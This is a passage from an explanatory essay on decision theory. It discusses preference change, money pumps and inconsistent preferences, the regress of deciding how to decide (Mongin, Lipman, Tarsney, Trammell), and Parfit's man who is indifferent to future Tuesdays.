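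Once she has this mixture, becoming fully contented is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 6.7, or about 7.1, so she takes that step too. She now works short hours, which she originally valued at 2, just as the paperclip maker ended up without paperclips. This assumes she expects each new worldview to last. Bernheim and colleagues prove that someone who foresees the whole process also ends up fully contented, though they may take more steps. If such a person can also choose how flexible to be in the next period, they make themselves as inflexible as possible for as long as they will still prefer long hours, to preserve part of their present outlook while accepting that they will eventually lose it.

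The model needs a common scale for the two worldviews, as Pettigrew's average does. It also treats λ as either a trait of the person or something they choose using the λ they already have. It can therefore predict how people with different values of λ will behave without settling which value anyone should have.

### Whether inconsistent preferences favour consistency

Every agent discussed so far has had a utility function to judge the alternatives with. An agent with inconsistent preferences has none, and Grace has asked whether it has any more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent.

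Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar even though it was content with each trade. By repeating these trades it could lose any amount, or gain any amount by trading in the opposite direction. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is also worth either one apple or two. Grace suggests that such an agent is implicitly indifferent between almost everything, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. Its preferences would then support changing them in any direction, including one that made them less consistent.

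This conclusion comes from combining the agent's preferences as if they were transitive, but they aren't. The agent prefers $2 to $1 when asked directly, even though transitivity would imply that it is indifferent between them. Grace acknowledged that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and was unsure whether an inconsistency might stay confined to one area.

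The best reason for the agent to trust its preference for more money over its willingness to make the trades is that the trades leave it worse off under both of its conflicting valuations. It ends up with the same number of apples and a dollar less, which is worse whether an apple is worth $1 or $2. Settling on any single price would prevent the loss, while valuing apples at anything from 50 cents to $3 would expose the agent to bigger losses. So becoming more consistent is better under either valuation, even though the two give different prices. AI Impacts gives a similar example of a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities and wastes effort by expanding into textiles one week and cutting back to its main business the next.

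This reply works less well for the academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The academic can agree that having A is better than having A with $60 less. But reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the cycle, so agreeing to this doesn't determine which one to reverse.

| Preference the academic reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
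| C over A | A, B, C |

Each reform goes against one present preference and keeps the other two, so counting the preferences preserved gives no reason to choose one reform over another. The academic could also avoid the loss without reforming, by refusing to continue once the dean's plan is clear. Avoiding waste is therefore a reason to change behaviour, but only sometimes a reason to change preferences.

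Partial reforms can make a person less consistent. Strohmaier and Messerli note that noticing an inconsistency may prompt someone to revise their preferences, but that changing a single preference can also create one. Someone who prefers David Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees cannot start preferring the Bee Gees to Bowie and stay consistent unless they change at least one other preference. Similarly, Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* shows that updating inconsistent probabilities by Bayes' rule can make them less consistent, depending on what the person observes.

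Pressure from outside could favour consistency even if the agent's own preferences don't. People who build an AI system want it to bring about particular results, so they have a reason to prevent it from valuing everything equally. *Agency and Coherence* argues that once a population contains consistent agents, they will exploit inconsistent ones, whereas an environment without other agents would cause inconsistent agents losses only by chance. If this exploitation occurs, it would help explain why consistent agents might become common, but reviews of research on people have found little sign of it. The threat of exploitation also wouldn't help the academic choose among the three orders, because they all protect equally well against the dean.

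## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent that scores a new utility function with its current one relies on a function it has not chosen. If it had to choose that function too, it would need an earlier standard to choose it by. The same problem arises with decision rules. An agent that wonders whether to maximise expected utility or to avoid the worst outcome needs a further rule to choose between the two, and then another rule to choose that one.

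The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes an infinite regress as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member generates the next. A regress can count against a theory because it reveals some other fault or because it is objectionable in itself. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle used a regress to attack the view that an act is intelligent only if intelligent planning came before it. He argued that planning is itself an act that can be intelligent or not, so intelligent planning would need earlier intelligent planning, and so on forever.

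Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an endless series is not always a problem. Game theorists often assume that every player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that, and so on. This assumption makes sense and can be restated without the series. Mongin considers a regress of decisions harmless if every level beyond some point yields the same recommendation.

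Three questions can start a regress of deciding how to decide. Someone choosing how much to save for retirement might ask how long to spend on the decision, a question that itself takes time to settle. They might ask whether to maximise expected utility or guard against poverty, and then how to deal with their uncertainty about that. Or they might ask what reason they have to maximise anything. These questions need separate answers, since someone who could calculate instantly would not care how long to spend but might still not know which rule is right.

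### The cost of deliberation

Savage raised the problem of computation costs in 1967 with the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Expected-utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, including the value of the digit, so they should compute it even if this costs more than the prize. If we subtract the cost of computing, they have to work out whether the computation is worth it, which also has a cost.

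Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with retirement savings. At first, the options are amounts to save. We then add ways of choosing an amount, then ways of choosing among those ways, and each addition seems as justified as the one before.

In 1988 Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser published an abstract model of this regress, which Mongin later adapted to a firm that wants to maximise profit. The firm's best output depends on the wage, e. A rule r specifies an output for each possible wage, and the firm employs programmers to work out the best rule. They earn the same wage, so the rule has a cost C(e, r). At the first level, the firm ignores this cost and chooses the most profitable output for each wage. At the second, it chooses the rule with the highest value of

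U(e, r(e)) − C(e, r),

where U is profit before programming costs. But the programmers also need time for this second calculation, which leaves out its own cost. A third level would include that cost but leave out another.

Mongin assumes that a rule with more possible results costs more. Suppose there are two possible wages, with the following profits before programming costs.

| | Produce 100 units | Produce 60 units |
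|---|---|---|
| Low wage | 50 | 40 |
| High wage | 5 | 20 |

The first-level rule is "produce 100 if the wage is low, 60 if it is high". Suppose a rule with two possible results costs 4 and a rule with one costs 1. When the wage is low, the first-level rule earns 50 − 4 = 46, but "always produce 100" earns 49. When the wage is high, the first-level rule earns 20 − 4 = 16, but "always produce 60" earns 19. The second-level rule is therefore "use 'always produce 100' if the wage is low and 'always produce 60' if it is high". This rule also has two possible results, so the third level replaces it for the same reason, and the series never settles. It would settle only if the same output were best at both wages.

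Mongin concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational, because the principle has different implications when we also apply it to how we apply it. But the level at which this firm stops changes only its rule, not its output, which is 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage. The firm would pass a test based on first-level decisions, which Mongin mentions but considers less plausible. With other costs, the level could affect output too.

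A defender of optimisation might object that every decision principle leads to a regress. Mongin answers that some series settle. For example, a firm could optimise up to some level and then keep the rule it has reached, although this might be very inefficient. The defender might also say that nobody can think through infinitely many levels. Mongin replies that economists who describe a firm as optimising still need to define the costs at every level, or they can claim only that it optimises up to a point. He admits that his argument against optimisation is not an impossibility theorem and that it works only if the burden of proof is on the defender.

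The regress does not cast doubt on the firm's goal, because the firm judges decisions at every level by profit. The levels differ only in which costs the firm counts.

### When the list of options is complete

Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) examines whether we can ever finish listing the agent's options. Suppose you can have $100 for certain or a payment that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You know what the second payment depends on but not how much it is. Besides choosing one of the two, you can try to find out whether the number is prime. If you don't know how hard that would be, you can look for a book of algorithms, and you may then be unsure which book to buy.

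Lipman looks for a *fixed point*, a set of options that already includes every way to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set. Combining all the finite levels does not usually produce one. For example, a procedure could include a question that first arises at level 1, another that first arises at level 2, and so on through every level. This procedure doesn't belong to any finite level, but it becomes available once we combine them. We must therefore add another level after all the finite ones, and then more after that.

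Lipman proves that the process ends if it continues through enough of these *transfinite* levels. Each procedure can use only a limited number of levels, though that number may be infinite. If the series is long enough, no procedure can use levels all the way up it, so every procedure already belongs to an earlier level and the next level adds nothing new.

The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions. Each computation must have finitely many possible results and draw on finitely many levels, and every procedure must have a maximum number of steps. Someone with a pocket calculator and an hour to decide would presumably meet these conditions.

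At the fixed point, we can assume that the agent chooses whatever looks best to it, since its options already include every way of thinking further. Economists work through the levels to find out what those options are, but the agent doesn't have to.

This result is compatible with Mongin's. Lipman's agent judges a procedure partly by the resources it is expected to use, whereas each of Mongin's calculations leaves out the resources it uses itself. But Lipman starts from the agent's impressions of how good the options are before it has calculated anything. He does not explain where these impressions come from, and they may be badly wrong. No procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so the agent must eventually rely on a judgement it has not worked out.

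Thorstad doubts that such long series describe a problem real people face, because thinking about how to think soon becomes more demanding and less useful. He also questions whether a choice is rational whenever a rational procedure produced it. Suppose someone books the first acceptable hotel room they find, much as Filipović would have Maurice choose a holiday. If their limits are $150 and five miles, they might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for $149. Their procedure may have been sensible even though the room they booked is worse, by their own utility function, than the one they rejected.

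### When to stop deliberating

Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that people in daily life stop deliberating after finitely many steps, and asks what makes this rational. Lin answers that they may stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer clearly better than acting.

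For example, if two hotels differ in price by at most $10 and a proper comparison would take an hour, a traveller may see no clear benefit in continuing. They don't need to calculate the exact value of an hour's thought, which would restart the regress. The person betting on a digit of π can refuse to compute it for the same reason. If someone sees no clear reason to continue, Lin's standard can justify their decision to stop even when another minute of thought would have saved them a lot of money.

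### Uncertainty about the right standard

Unlimited time would not help someone who doesn't know which standard is right. Suppose one theory of value assigns an act 0 and another assigns it 10, and you are unsure which theory is true and how to combine the two numbers. One rule weights them equally, which makes the act worth 5. Another gives 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to the second, which makes it worth 3. To resolve this disagreement, you can apply the same two sets of weights to 5 and 3, and then to the results.

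| Level | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4.16 | 4.176 | 0.016 |

The difference shrinks by four fifths at each level, and both values approach 25/6, or about 4.17. You may never learn which rule is right, but the answer matters less at each level. If the alternative is worth 4.5 by both theories, you can stop at level 2, because the act is worth less than 4.5 by both rules at that level and every later one. If the alternative is worth exactly 25/6, the rules will rank the options differently at every finite level, and you would need a proof about the whole series to show that the options are equally good.

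Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* discusses a theorem that Philip Trammell published in 2021 about when such a series converges. The theorem applies if you consider only finitely many rules at each level, every rule can value every act on a single shared scale, and, whenever the values from the level below differ, each rule's value lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

The finite levels are enough if the rules are also the same at every level and small changes in their starting values produce only small changes in their answers. Without these conditions, the difference might shrink from 10 to 9, then to 8.5, then to 8.25, and never fall below 8. You would then need another rule to deal with what remained. Trammell proves that the values still converge if the levels continue far enough into the transfinite.

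The need for a shared scale is the most serious restriction, as it was when Pettigrew added the utilities of Aneri's present and future selves. An alternative worth 5 according to both theories beats an act worth 4.17. If we double all the second theory's numbers, the act's value approaches 8.33 and the alternative's approaches 7.08, so you should now choose the act.

Changing the scale between levels can also prevent convergence. William MacAskill gives an example with two acts and two states of the world, with probabilities 18/23 and 5/23. One rule values an act by its expected value. The other takes the square root of the act's advantage over the worse act in each state, then averages the square roots, weighted by the states' probabilities.

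| | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| Value in state 1 (probability 18/23) | 0 | 1 |
| Value in state 2 (probability 5/23) | 4 | 0 |
| Expected value | 20/23 | 18/23 |
| Expected square root of advantage | 10/23 | 18/23 |

Act A is better by 2/23 under the first rule, and B is better by 8/23 under the second. Suppose the agent gives the first rule a probability of 18/23 and the second 5/23. If only differences matter and we may choose a new unit, A is ahead by 1 with probability 18/23 and B is ahead by 4 with probability 5/23. This is the original problem with the acts swapped. The next level swaps them back, and so on forever. Trammell avoids this by requiring all levels to use the same scale.

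The series can also fail to converge if some rules don't compromise between the values from the level below. One rule might always take the lowest value and another the highest. If both rules have nonzero probability, the values in the first example will range from 0 to 10 at every level.

A single rule of this kind can override all the others, however improbable it is. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, and you are 99% sure that you should judge it by its expected value and 1% sure that you should judge it by its lowest value. The expected value is 0.99 at level 1, about 0.98 at level 2 and 0.99ⁿ at level n. By level 917 it is below 0.0001, so you should apparently prefer a certain 0.0001 to the act, which is hard to believe.

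Tarsney adds that some familiar approaches fail these conditions. For instance, following the most probable theory is not a compromise. A perfect reasoner should probably also consider infinitely many rules, with no upper limit on the values they assign. He therefore looks for a solution that doesn't depend on convergence.

### A rule that applies to doubters

In Tarsney's view, the regress comes from assuming that a rule applies only to agents who believe it. An agent that doubts a rule would then need a higher rule to tell it how to handle the doubt. But a reasonable agent will have some doubt at every level, so it could never rationally do anything. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to agents whether or not they believe it.

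His second argument for this conclusion is that a general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject it. We could avoid this only if people's beliefs about what is rational were always correct, but it would then be hard to say what those beliefs were about.

Tarsney's candidate is the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to respond appropriately to their beliefs about what they have reason to do. For people who are unsure, he takes it to mean choosing the option with the highest average value across the theories, weighted by each theory's probability. In the example with values of 0 and 10, if you consider the theories equally likely, the act is worth 5. Doubts about this method don't change that value, so the principle requires choosing the act over an alternative worth 4.5, even though the repeated weighting gave the act only 4.17.

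We could stop the regress earlier by requiring people to follow the correct theory of value whatever they believe. Tarsney rejects this because of an example from Abelard Podgorski. You can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely results. The results are worth 1 and −2 on one theory of value, and −2 and 1 on a second. The gamble's expected value is −0.5 on both theories, so someone following the correct one would take the safe option. But suppose you know that the first result will occur if and only if the first theory is true. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. Tarsney's method recommends the gamble, because it counts each theory's values only for the result that occurs if that theory is true.

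His method also needs a shared scale. He proposes treating different scales as different theories and assigning probabilities to them.

Tarsney treats the enkratic principle as the exception because believing an act to be irrational is not the same as believing there is a reason against it. People can therefore follow the principle and respond to all the reasons they think they have, even if they doubt that following it is rational. But if they also believe they have a strong reason to be rational, their doubts may affect what they think they have reason to do, and the principle would then have to take those doubts into account.

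### Whether maximising needs a reason

A Humean who thinks no ends are correct or incorrect cannot be unsure which utility function is correct. But someone might still ask why the Humean should maximise utility.

*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that the theory cannot supply a reason to maximise utility. Piper treats maximising utility as an end that ranks above all an agent's other ends, which the agent must revise when they conflict with it. We can't persuade someone to adopt this end by saying that it would maximise utility, because that is a reason only for someone who already accepts it. If we appeal to a higher rule of maximisation, we must justify that rule too. The reason must therefore be independent of utility, but the theory recognises no such reasons. If Sylvester the dentist asked why he should pursue the career that best satisfies his ends overall, we could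 only repeat that it does.

Hume answered a similar demand for reasons in 1751. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy, and if you ask why he wants that, he will say sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain, and Hume thought he didn't need one, because reasons cannot go on forever and must end in something people want for its own sake.

Hume's answer covers particular ends, but Piper asks about the rule for organising them. A Humean can reply that maximising utility is not a further end. If utility only summarises preferences that satisfy the axioms, as constructivists hold, anyone with such preferences already prefers the options with the highest expected utility. We then need a reason to satisfy the axioms. For transitivity, the money pump provides a reason that does not rely on the concept of utility. The academic who paid the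 dean $60 for nothing only has to prefer more money to less to see that something has gone wrong.

But this argument assumes that people should not defeat their own ends. Humeans would be arguing in a circle if they justified that assumption by appealing to people's ends. Moderate Humeans must therefore accept, much as Tarsney does, one requirement that applies to people whether or not they care about it. Extreme Humeans can reject the requirement, but then they cannot call the academic irrational.

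### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought some ends are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone else. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt and that he will be the one to suffer. Parfit thought this attitude was irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

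Suppose the man has an operation booked for Wednesday that will cause 5 units of pain. On Monday, he can pay a small fee to move it to Tuesday, when it would cause 50.

| | Value of Tuesday operation | Value of Wednesday operation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 0 | −5 | Tuesday |
| On Tuesday | −50 | −5 | Wednesday |

On Monday his utility function is consistent, and he maximises it by moving the operation to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay again to move it back. A Humean can criticise him for wasting two fees if he knew this would happen. But if the hospital doesn't allow a second change, he will have the operation on Tuesday and suffer 50 units of pain. A Humean then has no grounds for calling his Monday choice irrational. The Humean might accept this and suggest that the man seems irrational only because we imagine an ordinary person, who would have other desires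 that conflict with this one.

If Parfit is right, some utility functions are irrational even though they are consistent. Broome's requirement of indifference would also imply this. The demand for reasons can then end in facts about what is worth caring about. But Sylvester can rule out indifference to future Tuesdays and still not know how to weigh poetry against income. Someone who agrees with Parfit may also be unsure which other ends are irrational, and would then need to decide how to act under that uncertainty.
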